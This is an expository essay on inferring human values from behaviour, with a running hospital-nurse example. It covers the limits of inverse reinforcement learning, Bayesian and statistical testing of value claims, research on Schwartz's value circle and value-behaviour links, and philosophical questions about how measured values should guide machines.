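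In the last row, someone compares a single year of nights with nothing, which separates that year from the post it leads to. But a nurse can only imagine a year of nights without its consequences, not work one, so these choices are closer to questionnaire answers than to behaviour. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the errors, as Thurstone's distances do.

If a machine only has to choose well in the environment where it learned, most of the ambiguity is harmless, because nearly all the reward functions that fit the data recommend the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. On the same roads, it may not matter which of the reward functions that fit those trips is the true one.

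The difference between the two sets of rewards matters more once the environment changes. Suppose the hospital decides that only 60 per cent of nurses who do a year of nights will get the higher-grade post, and the rest will get nothing. Suppose also that getting nothing has a reward of zero in both cases. Under the old rewards, nights are worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 2 and moving now is worth 3, so the nurse should move now. Under the shaped rewards, nights are worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.2 and moving now is worth 2, so the nurse should choose nights. The two would still agree if we gave failure a shaped reward of −6, as the shaping formula requires. But nobody had ever failed to get the post, so we could not have learned that value from the record.

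Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still imply any rewards at all wherever the new rules differ from the old. Their result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, but the example shows that the worry is realistic.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour as a player's exact reward, rather than for the exact reward itself. Even this weaker goal can be impossible to reach if the researcher has watched only one fixed pair of strategies.

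### The nurse who always fails

The discussion so far assumes a roughly rational agent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour, so they have to infer both parts at once.

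Take a nurse who volunteers for nights whenever possible. At least three accounts fit:

- The nurse has goal R, which nights serve, and plans perfectly.
- The nurse has the opposite goal, −R, and always does the worst possible thing for it.
- The nurse has no goal and just follows the rule "volunteer for nights".

Watching the nurse in new environments won't show whether they perfectly succeed at R or perfectly fail at −R, because both produce the same behaviour everywhere. Asking the nurse doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour. A nurse who always fails at −R would give the answer that serves −R worst, and a nurse who always succeeds at R would give the same answer.

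Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Since we can calculate the behaviour from any complete account, no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The third account is barely longer than that program, because it consists of the behaviour plus an instruction to ignore goals. We can write the first account almost as briefly with a reward of one point for doing whatever the nurse does and no points for anything else. Changing R to −R and reversing the planner adds almost nothing to an account's length.

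A realistic account has to be longer because it must also specify which choices were mistakes and how serious they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A realistic account of these people would have to include how much the digits distorted their offers for chocolate, and why they seemed to matter less for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour doesn't contain this information. They call this part of their argument a conjecture, and the length of an account also depends on the programming language it is written in. Still, it is hard to see how a record of offers alone could show which were too high.

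Simplicity may still help with prediction. If the shortest program for the nurse's behaviour works by checking which ward most needs help, then even the account with no goals includes that calculation. The calculation just isn't labelled a goal there, and no further behaviour by the nurse could show whether it should be.

Being unable to single out a person's values may have serious practical consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible. Behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because any reward function fits the behaviour if we choose the right planner.

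Nobody would believe that a nurse fails at everything they try to do. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people understand each other because they share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Davidson's assumption that a speaker is mostly rational is one of these. But behaviour can also fit more than one set of values in cases where sensible people disagree. A nurse who plans every spring to leave the night shift, but never does, may value the extra pay more than they admit or may be putting off something they really want.

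### Wrong assumptions about mistakes

Most researchers assume some planner and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how wrong a planner can be before the inferred reward function ranks ways of behaving incorrectly. If the researcher assumes perfect rationality, any error in that assumption can make the ranking wrong. A researcher who assumes noisy rationality can safely be wrong only about the amount of noise, because that mistake multiplies every reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

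A researcher who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong values. Suppose the impatient colleague chooses nights 27 per cent of the time, and a researcher knows that nights are worth −1 and moving now is worth 3, but wrongly assumes that γ is 0.5. The colleague's choices imply that choosing nights has a total value of 2, including the discounted value of the higher-grade post. Since −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2, the researcher concludes that the post is worth 6, when it is actually worth 10.

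This mistake is likely because a constant discount factor is only an assumption. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, so that a year's delay matters more when it starts now than when it starts in ten years. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the earlier identifiability results all assume a constant factor.

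Irrationality makes values harder to infer mainly when the observer misunderstands it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that when the observer knows which bias a person has, some biases make the reward function harder to infer and others make it easier. Wrongly assuming that the person is rational apart from random errors reduced accuracy far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward at the bottom of a grid because a larger one at the top is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes foresight concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

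Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They first prove that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause an enormous error in the inferred rewards, but the proof requires the planner to be wrong at exactly the actions in the data. They then add a condition, roughly that once increasing a reward starts to make an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes the action more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred rewards is at most a constant times the error in the planner, so improving the planner lowers this limit. Hong and colleagues also found that better planners tended to give more accurate rewards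 in simple simulated tasks and in a computer game played by real people.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate study what could go wrong with a small error, while Hong and colleagues study what happens on average when their condition holds. Hong and colleagues also assume that the right planner would yield a unique reward function, which sets aside the problem of shaping. They admit that some simple navigation tasks violate their condition. Finding out whether nurses satisfy it requires watching them pursue goals that the researcher already knows.

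### A few drives behind many values

Another approach is to limit which reward functions count as plausible. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), Zarncke proposes that evolution could influence motivation only through a few drives, perhaps around ten. Human values would then vary along only a few dimensions, which should make them much easier to learn. Using a 2004 formula by Pieter Abbeel and Ng, Zarncke calculates that a machine would need at least 20 billion demonstrations to learn values with 1,000 dimensions, and about 200 times fewer with ten.

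That still leaves about 100 million demonstrations, and the formula does not quite support the conclusion. It gives a sufficient number, so fewer might be enough. It also concerns how many demonstrations a machine needs to perform about as well as the person, and Rawat and Rust explain that a machine can do this with the wrong reward function. Having few dimensions does not solve the problem of opposite goals either, since −R has as many dimensions as R. Knowing what the drives are would help more than knowing how many there are. If we knew that nobody likes night work for its own sake, for instance, we could reject the shaped rewards in the first example.

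Readers of Zarncke's proposal also doubted that simple drives imply simple values. When one noted that a single direction in a language model's internal activity can shift it between good and bad behaviour, another answered that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. A person's values also depend on what they have learned, so a few inborn drives could produce complicated values if the person's life is complicated.

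Zarncke suggests a test of whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of a person's answers to questions about values should improve quickly at first, then much more slowly after about 150 comparisons. This prediction can be proved wrong, which is a strength, but a narrow set of questions would produce the same pattern even if values had many more dimensions, because questions about pay, for example, won't reveal how someone feels about honesty. The test would have to use questions from many areas of life, written by people who don't know which drives Zarncke has in mind.

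### From means to ends

People never get the chance to show most of their values through their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having seen the cousin near one. We can infer this because a scorpion threatens health, which the cousin surely values. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should infer values from other values in the same way, by working out which things are means to others.

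If an outcome o matters partly because it makes another outcome x more likely, its value to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + [P(x|o) − P(x|not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)],

where r(o) is how much the person values o for itself. Suppose Miriam rates catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccine lowers her risk from 20 to 8 per cent. If she gets nothing else from the injection, it is worth 0.12 × 100 = 12 to her. The inference also works backwards, since a machine that sees her get vaccinated can guess that she wants to avoid flu.

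The backward inference, from behaviour to values, is much weaker, because Miriam may be getting the vaccine to keep her job. De Font-Reaulx objects that inverse reinforcement learning would lead us to conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. That is a real risk, but inverse reinforcement learning models do separate immediate rewards from later ones. However, behaviour in one environment doesn't show how much of an action's value comes from each, and de Font-Reaulx's formula has the same problem. For example, the nurse who likes night shifts and the nurse who puts up with them differ only in which part of V comes from r.

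Values based on false beliefs raise a further problem, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Someone may value smoking only because they think it is harmless. The formula describes this person correctly, but it does not determine whether a machine should act on the value they have or the one they would have if they knew the facts.

### Testing the assumptions

Behaviour can test assumptions about means and ends, provided everyone accepts that people are roughly competent. If Miriam wants the vaccine only to avoid flu, she should lose interest when a doctor tells her it doesn't work against this year's strain. If she still wants it, she has some other reason. Researchers can test a list of drives in a similar way, by using it to predict choices in situations that weren't used to draw it up.

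Behaviour cannot test the assumption of rough competence. If Miriam wanted flu and always failed to get it, she would also turn down the useless vaccine. We have good reasons to reject this account, but they come from our general understanding of people, so even unlimited behavioural data would not determine anyone's values on its own. Experiments could settle whether it would do so once we assume rough competence.

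A hospital group could start by measuring how far ahead nurses plan and how often they make mistakes, using tasks with cash prizes in which the goal is clearly to win more money. It would then randomly assign wards to different rules for several months. On some wards, a year of night shifts would lead to a better post. On others it would not, and on others nurses would receive a bonus either immediately or a year later. Researchers would find every reward function that fits the nurses' behaviour on half the wards, then publish what each one predicts for the other half before seeing those results.

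If all the surviving reward functions predict the same choices and the nurses make those choices, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for wards like these. If the predictions differ, the nurses' choices will rule out some of the functions, and the researchers can design the next set of rules to separate the rest. If every function predicts wrongly, either the nurses' values changed with the rules or their mistakes on the ward differ from their mistakes in the cash tasks. Restoring the old rules on some wards would help show which explanation is right.

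## What would statistically confirm a claim about values

Suppose the hospital stops paying extra for nights and the nurse keeps volunteering for them. This counts against the explanation that the nurse was doing it for the money, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much. We multiply the probability we gave each explanation beforehand by the probability that the nurse would keep volunteering if that explanation were true. We then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

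Suppose we initially thought money was the most likely explanation, ahead of habit or a preference for quiet work. A nurse who came for the money might carry on for a while without noticing the change in pay, so we give carrying on a probability of 0.2 under that explanation. We give it 0.8 under the other two, since neither depends on pay.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of carrying on | Product | Probability after |
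|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Quiet work | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Habit | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Money drops from the most likely explanation to the least likely. Quiet is still one and a half times as probable as habit, because what happened was equally probable under both explanations. To separate them, we need an event that is more probable under one than the other. If the night ward becomes the busiest in the hospital, we might expect a nurse who likes quiet to stay with probability 0.2 and a nurse with a habit to stay with probability 0.7. If the nurse stays again, and we keep 0.2 for money, the probability of habit rises to 0.62 and that of quiet falls to 0.27.

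A value postulate is about many people, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose 20% of the nurses who are there for the money would carry on without the extra pay, as would 80% of the others. If 56 of 100 nurses carry on, about 40 of the 100 were there for the money, since 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56. The count doesn't show how many of the other 60 were there for the quiet and how many out of habit.

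The result depends on the 0.2 and the 0.8. A researcher who picks those numbers after seeing the rota can make money look as likely or unlikely an explanation as they please. The calculation also covers only the listed explanations, so nothing the nurse does can make duty more probable, because duty isn't on the list.

### Why more data can make a test easier

Most theories of values predict only a direction, not a number like 0.2. For example, a theory might predict that nurses who value duty more will cover more shifts. Researchers usually test such a prediction by asking whether the observed relationship would be improbable if the value and the behaviour were unrelated. If so, they call the result significant and count it in the theory's favour.

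Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that better measurement makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A physicist's theory typically predicts a value, so better measurements narrow the band in which the result has to fall. A psychologist's theory typically predicts only that a difference lies on one side of zero. Almost all human characteristics are related at least slightly, so better measurements make a difference easier to detect whether or not the theory is true. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, Meehl and David Lykken found significant relationships in 91 per cent of the pairs formed from 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking.

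With enough data, a psychologist will nearly always find some relationship, and a theory with no merit has an even chance of predicting its direction correctly. Meehl compared this to a meteorologist who predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. Meehl (1990) added that more reliable measures and better designs have the same effect as larger samples.

As an invented example of the paradox, suppose duty correlates with covered shifts at 0.2 if the theory about duty is right. If the theory is wrong, the correlation is still 0.05 or −0.05, for reasons unrelated to duty.

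| | 100 nurses | 10,000 nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the theory is right | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Chance of passing if the theory is wrong | 7% | 50% |
| Passing multiplies the odds on the theory by | about 9 | 2 |

The larger study isn't really worse, since it would show whether the correlation was 0.2 or 0.05. The researcher loses that information by reporting only that the result was positive and significant. In *Rationality in Psychological Research*, Serlin and Lapsley answered Meehl with the good-enough principle, under which researchers state beforehand how close to the prediction a result must come. If the nurses' correlation had to be clearly above 0.1, a wrong theory would almost never pass with 10,000 nurses.

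Meehl also complained that reviewers weigh successes and failures equally, treating a theory as well supported if it has more successes than failures. A worthless theory tested ten times with perfect precision has about a 17 per cent chance of seven or more successes. A clever researcher can also usually blame a failure on some doubtful detail of the experiment.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), accepts Meehl's diagnosis but doesn't want psychologists to imitate physics, because any exact model of human behaviour will grossly oversimplify it. He would have them build the best model they can and replace it when data show where it fails. A reader of the post added that a directional prediction can be a good test if the opposite result was a real possibility. Schwartz's claim that hardship makes people value security more is a fair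 example, since most values matter less to people when circumstances block them.

### The value circle as a prediction

A theory can also make a bold prediction about a pattern rather than a number. Schwartz's theory predicts the order of ten values around a circle, which is one of 181,440 possible orders. Even allowing for the overlap in meaning between neighbouring values, this rules out far more than the prediction that "duty goes with covered shifts".

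For years, researchers assessed the evidence for the circle by looking at plots and judging whether the values fell in the right places. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, ran what they describe as the first statistical test. They used two sets of 23 samples, with 10,857 people from 27 countries in total. They compared versions of the theory that differed in the number of values and in whether the gaps between neighbouring values were equal. For each version, they specified in advance how the correlations between values should compare, then measured how far the actual correlations departed from this.

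The data supported ten distinct values, but not a simple circle with equal gaps between them. Schwartz and Boehnke preferred a modified version of a circle with unequal gaps. Such changes make it easier to fit a theory to the data, but the same version did best in both sets of samples, so it is unlikely to reflect only the quirks of one set.

*A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (Perrinjaquet and colleagues, 2007) found little support for the circle in French and Swiss samples, mainly because some values correlated too closely to tell apart. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) pointed out that Schwartz and Boehnke had pooled their samples, which could hide differences between cultures. It also warned that the usual plotting method tends to produce circles.

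Steinmetz and colleagues gathered 318 tables of correlations covering 251,239 people and grouped tables with similar patterns into eight clusters. They then tested how well the circle fit each cluster. The table shows six of the eight clusters. The measure of misfit is 0 when the fit is perfect, and they accepted a misfit below 0.06.

| Main source of the data | People | Misfit | Order of the values |
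|---|---|---|---|
| Latin European and Latin American students | 18,615 | 0.046 | Almost exactly as predicted |
| Latin European and English-speaking countries | 17,077 | 0.000 | Self-direction slightly out of place |
| German-speaking and Nordic countries | 86,337 | 0.057 | Self-direction slightly out of place |
| English-speaking and Latin American countries, mostly the older survey | 4,743 | 0.038 | All ten values in one half of the circle |
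| Eastern Europe | 74,136 | 0.080 | Two clumps |
| Culturally mixed | 20,220 | 0.092 | Two clumps |

In the other two clusters, security was not where Schwartz's theory places it. The most serious failure was that the values formed two groups, with openness and self-enhancement in one and conservation and concern for others in the other. This is one broad opposition, whereas the theory predicts two. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that this opposition may separate modern from traditional outlooks.

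The cluster in the fourth row fits well statistically, but its values do not form the predicted circle at all, probably because people who rated one value highly tended to rate them all highly. Thurston (2021), in *Evaluation of Structural Equation Modeling (SEM) Fit Indices*, found that three common measures of fit, including the one in the table, too readily accept structures that aren't circular. A fourth measure accurately distinguished circular structures from others. Thurston advises researchers to plot where each value falls before concluding that the values form a circle.

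So the circle has passed a demanding test in some populations and failed it in others. These results support it better than a long list of significant correlations would, but they don't support a claim about everyone.

### How well values predict behaviour

The circle describes only how questionnaire scores relate to one another, so it could fit the data perfectly even if values had no effect on what anyone did. To test whether values are linked to behaviour, Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, chose behaviours that should express each of the ten values and compared how often people did them with how important people considered the value. Each group of behaviours correlated most strongly with the value it was meant to express, and also correlated positively with that value's neighbours on the circle.

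Stimulation and tradition values related strongly to behaviour, while hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction values related moderately. Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence values related only marginally to behaviour.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the weak result. Nearly everyone helps a sick relative, whatever they value, because others expect it. This is plausible, but Meehl distrusted this kind of explanation because it protects the theory from unfavourable evidence. It would become acceptable if someone used it to predict something new, for instance that benevolence correlates more strongly with helping where nobody expects help.

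*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues) reports that researchers have usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour. By psychologists' usual convention, that means correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. If duty correlates at 0.3 with covered shifts, about 60 per cent of the nurses who are above the median for duty will also be above the median for covered shifts. At 0.1 the figure is 53 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

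Weak correlations don't prove that values matter little. Many things besides duty affect whether a nurse covers a particular shift, but their effects partly cancel out over a year. Suppose each decision correlates at 0.1 with duty and at 0.05 with every other decision. The number of shifts covered out of 50 will then correlate at 0.38 with duty. Lee and colleagues add that a value may predict behaviour better among people who consider it important, in which case a single correlation across everyone would understate its influence on them.

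Opposing motives for the same behaviour can also obscure each other's effects. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) discusses behaviours that express one value for some people and an opposing value for others. For example, one nurse may take night shifts for excitement and another out of obedience to the ward manager. Both values then influence individual nurses, but neither may correlate with night shifts across the whole staff.

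Skimina and colleagues looked for links between values and behaviour without choosing the behaviours to suit the theory. They asked 703 people how often they did each of 209 everyday things, then picked out the ten that correlated most strongly with each of 19 values. But selecting the strongest correlations introduces a different bias. Even if none of the behaviours were related to a value, the ten highest of the 209 correlations would still average about 0.08 in a sample this size, so each list needs checking on new people.

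Their second study contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week and collected 9,416 reports. In each report, participants described what they had been doing in the past quarter of an hour and rated how important various values had been to them during that time. This leaves people little time to forget, but they can still infer how important a value was from what they did. Someone who has just driven their mother to the doctor may conclude that caring must have been important to them.

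When people report both their values and their behaviour, a shared answering style can inflate the correlation between them, as it can with needs and well-being. Suppose valuing duty and covering shifts really correlate at 0.2, and 60 per cent of the variation in each self-report reflects what it is meant to measure. Another 20 per cent comes from a wish to look good, which affects both answers, and the rest is noise. The self-reports will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.32. If the researcher counts covered shifts from the rota instead, the correlation will be √0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.15, roughly half as large.

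This matters because most of the evidence above is self-reported. Recorded behaviour, such as Kalimeri and colleagues' web and app records, has given weaker results, though browsing may reveal less about values than more important choices would.

*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes a study in which people read about situations with two possible actions and said which they would choose. Their values were related to their choices, but this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for how attractive each action seemed. We should expect this if values affect choices by making some actions attractive, just as hunger would stop predicting who eats if we controlled for how much each person wanted the food.

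### Inferring motives from choices in a game

Games let researchers record every choice and decide what each one could reveal. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) uses a game in which one player chooses between two ways of allocating points to themselves and another player, who has no say.

One choice rarely identifies a motive. Suppose someone chooses 3 points each over 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player. They may be generous and count the other player's points as worth 0.6 of their own, which makes the equal split worth 4.8 and the alternative 4.6. Or they may not care about the other player's points but dislike inequality, and subtract half a point for every point of difference. The equal split is then worth 3 and the alternative 2.5. A second choice separates these motives by offering either 3 points each or 3 for the chooser and 5 for the other player.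 The generous chooser will give the other player 5, while the one who dislikes inequality will choose the equal split again.

Stanley and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to this problem, as we did with the nurse, but used a continuous range of possible weights instead of three explanations. Each observed choice raises the probability of the weights that made it likely. They wanted to describe how people judge one another's motives, so they asked 83 people to predict the choices of four computer players, whose goals ranged from maximising everyone's points to losing their own. A lower score in the table means that a model's predictions were closer to the participants' predictions.

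| Model of how people predict | Score |
|---|---|
| Continuous weights, updated after every choice | 5,811 |
| Best of over 15,000 models with a few types of player | about 8,470 |
| Starting beliefs that never change | 10,684 |
| Only the last choice counts | 12,058 |
| Random guessing | 13,272 |

Three more familiar typologies, such as good and evil players, scored worse than random guessing. Stanley and colleagues fixed the starting beliefs in these typologies instead of fitting them to the participants, which made the typologies easy to beat. The comparison with 15,000 fitted models is more convincing. Testing all the models on predictions they had not been fitted to would be stricter still.

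Stanley and colleagues also tested whether their method could recover weights they already knew. In 945 simulated pairings, the estimate of how much a chooser cared about the other player correlated at 0.89 with the true value after 24 rounds. The estimates were less accurate when choosers were erratic. This shows that the method works if people choose as the model assumes. Even then, it recovers only relative weights, because doubling all the weights and the noise would leave behaviour unchanged.

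In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting with real partners. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for what the choosers wanted and selected one with seven parameters. Most people gave some weight to a stranger's points and about nine times as much to their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, but the predictors expected the reverse. If the estimates are right, people judging others can update their beliefs sensibly and still start from a mistaken view of what others want.

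We don't know how far these weights apply outside the game. Stanley and colleagues argue that every social situation, including tipping and voting on taxes, involves one's own gain, another's gain and the gap between them. Even if so, people could weigh these differently when the other person is a patient or a rival. The students also played for points and had eight seconds to decide. Because they kept meeting the same partners and swapping roles, some may have been generous in the hope of getting something back. The weight a nurse gives to a stranger's points would be evidence of a value if it predicted how often the rota shows that nurse covering for colleagues. This is worth checking because Chen and colleagues found that consistency in an experiment did not carry over to the supermarket.

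### How much evidence is enough

No calculation so far shows when to stop testing and accept a claim. Churchman argued in *Theory of Experimental Inference* (1948) that accepting a hypothesis depends on what people mean to do with it. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of the argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

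The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Other people can use those probabilities in their own decisions. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and being wrong about it may do more harm in some than in others. For example, the probability that a batch of vaccine is safe may be high enough to give it to animals but not to children.

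Suppose the hospital is deciding whether to abolish the night premium permanently. By abolishing it, the hospital gains one unit if nurses don't work nights for the money, but loses ten if they do and they leave. It should abolish the premium only if the probability that money isn't the reason is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The nurse's behaviour brought this probability to only 0.80. If the loss were three units, the threshold would be 0.75 and the same evidence would be enough. Jeffrey would have the researcher report 0.80 and leave the decision to the hospital.

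Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.80 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.80. Jeffrey answered that being fairly confident of something differs from accepting a claim about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems right about that, but researchers also make many smaller decisions before they have a probability to report, such as whether to leave out nurses who never heard about the pay change. In principle they could attach a probability to each decision, but in practice they make most of them without one. They can at least publish how the result changes when they decide differently.

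For a science of values, this argument appears circular, because how bad it would be to abolish the premium by mistake depends partly on how much nurses value money, which the research is meant to discover. The hospital can avoid the circularity by estimating the nurses' loss separately under each explanation, as large if they care about money and small if they don't. But even a perfect measurement of what nurses value would not determine how much their loss should count against the hospital's savings.

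Results from a few hospitals could strongly support the claim that most nurses value helping colleagues for its own sake, if defenders and critics of the claim wrote down their predictions first. Each side would state the probability that fewer than a fifth of nurses, between a fifth and a half, or more than half will answer an unpaid request that nobody else can see. The hospitals would then record who comes. Suppose the defenders give a probability of 0.6 that more than half will come, and the critics give 0.1. If more than half come at one hospital, the odds on the claim are multiplied by six. Three independent hospitals with that result would multiply the odds by 216.

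The three results would not be independent if nurses at every hospital suspected that someone was watching, so each hospital should conceal its request in a different way. The predictions must also allow for results that would count against the postulate. If its defenders give a probability of 0.1 to a result of fewer than a fifth, and its critics give 0.6, that result at a single hospital would cut the odds in favour of the postulate to a sixth of their previous value.

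## Whether a measured value should guide a machine or an institution

People can accept the same measurement of a value and disagree about what should follow from it. Suppose most nurses at all three hospitals answer an unpaid request that nobody else can see. The hospitals then have good evidence that nurses value helping colleagues for its own sake. One manager might use this evidence to argue for more staff, so that nurses no longer have to give up their evenings. Another might cut staff, knowing that nurses will fill the gaps without pay.

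The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that statements about what is the case do not logically imply anything about what ought to be. To get from "nurses value helping colleagues" to "the hospital ought to hire more staff", we have to add a premise that we cannot get from a rota, such as "employers ought not to exploit what their staff care about".

Researchers sometimes conclude that judging what ought to be is outside their role. In *Can the Search for Social Values Be Supported by Science?*, Gella (1968) retells a story about the US Department of Agriculture under President Roosevelt. The department invited social scientists to conferences on rural life, but they would not discuss which goals were desirable because they considered themselves competent only on matters of fact. The department turned to philosophers and religious leaders instead.

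### From needs to obligations

Gella accepted Hume's point about logic but thought that some facts about a society come close to being obligations. For example, "man has to eat" also means "man ought to eat", because people can refuse food, but a society whose members all refused it would not last. Every group also needs the norm "do not betray the group". But this argument only establishes what a group must do to survive. A criminal gang needs loyalty too, yet most of us would want its members to betray it.

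Avoidable harm is a better starting point. Nurses who need sleep will, by definition, be harmed without it, but we still have to add the premise that people ought to prevent serious harm when they reasonably can. That premise doesn't come from observation, but few people deny it, and those who do usually object when they are the ones harmed. The argument's main weakness is that it applies to few decisions. It gives the hospital a reason to let nurses sleep, but it doesn't help the hospital choose between quieter wards and higher pay for nurses who are already healthy and secure.

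### What people would want if they knew more

Another proposal is to serve informed preferences, which are the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. This works well for a nurse who volunteers for nights only because they mistakenly think the day rota is full. The hospital should give this nurse day shifts, even though their past choices suggest they prefer nights.

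We have no fully informed people to observe, but *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a post on an online forum, argues that we can still study empirically what such people would value. We could investigate whether a series of arguments, each with premises people accept, could bring them to radically different moral views that they are satisfied with. We could also investigate whether everyone would end up with the same views or different arguments would lead to different ones. If everyone would converge, a machine could aim for those shared values; otherwise, it might have to rely on something like a vote.

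One commenter doubted that moral reasoning has much effect. The commenter read the research as showing that people mostly use such reasoning to justify views they already hold, and that attitudes changed by an argument can revert within days. The post's author had moved from conservative evangelical ethics to utilitarianism, but conceded that time spent among moral philosophers might give a misleading impression of how other people reason.

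Researchers could give groups of nurses the same arguments in different orders, then ask about their values immediately and again six months later. Lasting agreement between the groups would be impressive, but it would only show what nurses value after hearing those arguments, and someone would have had to decide which arguments were fair to include. To act on the result, the hospital would also have to assume that it should serve these later values instead of the earlier ones.

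### Dewey and the burnt houses

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that Hume's followers had separated facts from values too sharply. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he distinguished prizing a thing, which is simply caring about it, from appraising it, which is judging whether it is worthwhile, given what it requires and what it leads to. Appraisals involve predictions, so experience can correct them.

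Dewey borrowed a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get more pork. The pork does taste good, but their mistake is to value it without considering what they destroy to get it. Once they take the lost houses into account, they should want something different.

A hospital could test a valuation by acting on it. If nurses value control over their hours, the hospital could let them set their own shifts for six months. If many end up exhausted and the wards are short of staff at weekends, the nurses may decide that they want a say in the rota but not complete control. They would then have learned something about what is worth wanting, as well as how to get it.

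Exhaustion counts against the scheme only because people mind being exhausted, so the test relies on another value. Dewey could reply that we can test that value too, as long as we don't doubt all our values at once. This describes well how sensible people revise their aims, but it helps less when nurses like the new rota and patients don't, because the two groups judge the same consequences by different values.

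### Wanting only what one can get

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people adjust to what is available to them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites Amartya Sen for the worry that such preferences may not reflect what people would ideally want. Suppose a hospital has rejected a nurse for a specialist post four times, and the nurse no longer wants it. The nurse says so sincerely and ignores every advertisement for similar jobs. Software that learned from this record would stop showing the nurse specialist vacancies, which would be correct according to the nurse's present preferences.

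Adapting to circumstances is sometimes reasonable, as when a fifty-year-old nurse gives up hope of running in the Olympics. It is also common. Schwartz found that people usually come to care more about values they can easily act on, so any measured ranking of values partly reflects what people's circumstances have allowed.

An approach based on needs works well in cases of severe deprivation, since malnourished people need food whether or not they still hope for it. But the nurse can live without the specialist post, so the approach gives little guidance here unless repeated rejection has damaged the nurse's health or autonomy.

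Appealing to informed preference may not help, because the nurse may already know everything about the post. We could ask instead what the nurse would want if the hospital had never rejected them, but we have no data on that person, who would have had a different career.

Dewey's approach suggests letting the nurse try the post. The hospital could offer a three-month trial to a random half of the nurses who had given up applying, and later ask all of them whether they want such a post. If those who tried it are much keener, the earlier lack of interest was a poor guide to what they would value. They may also have adapted to the new post. It is reasonable to give their later preference more weight because they now know both jobs, but that depends on a judgement about evidence and fairness that the trial can't settle.

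### Values with a suspicious origin

A value's origin may make it doubtful, even in people who have never been deprived. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any grounds for it.

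Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the premise that natural selection shaped our values, and that it favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, whether or not it is morally right. The conclusion is that our holding a value is no evidence that we ought to hold it. This is awkward for anyone who defines human values as the preferences that evolution gave to nearly everyone, because the shared origin that makes a preference count as a human value is also a reason to distrust it.

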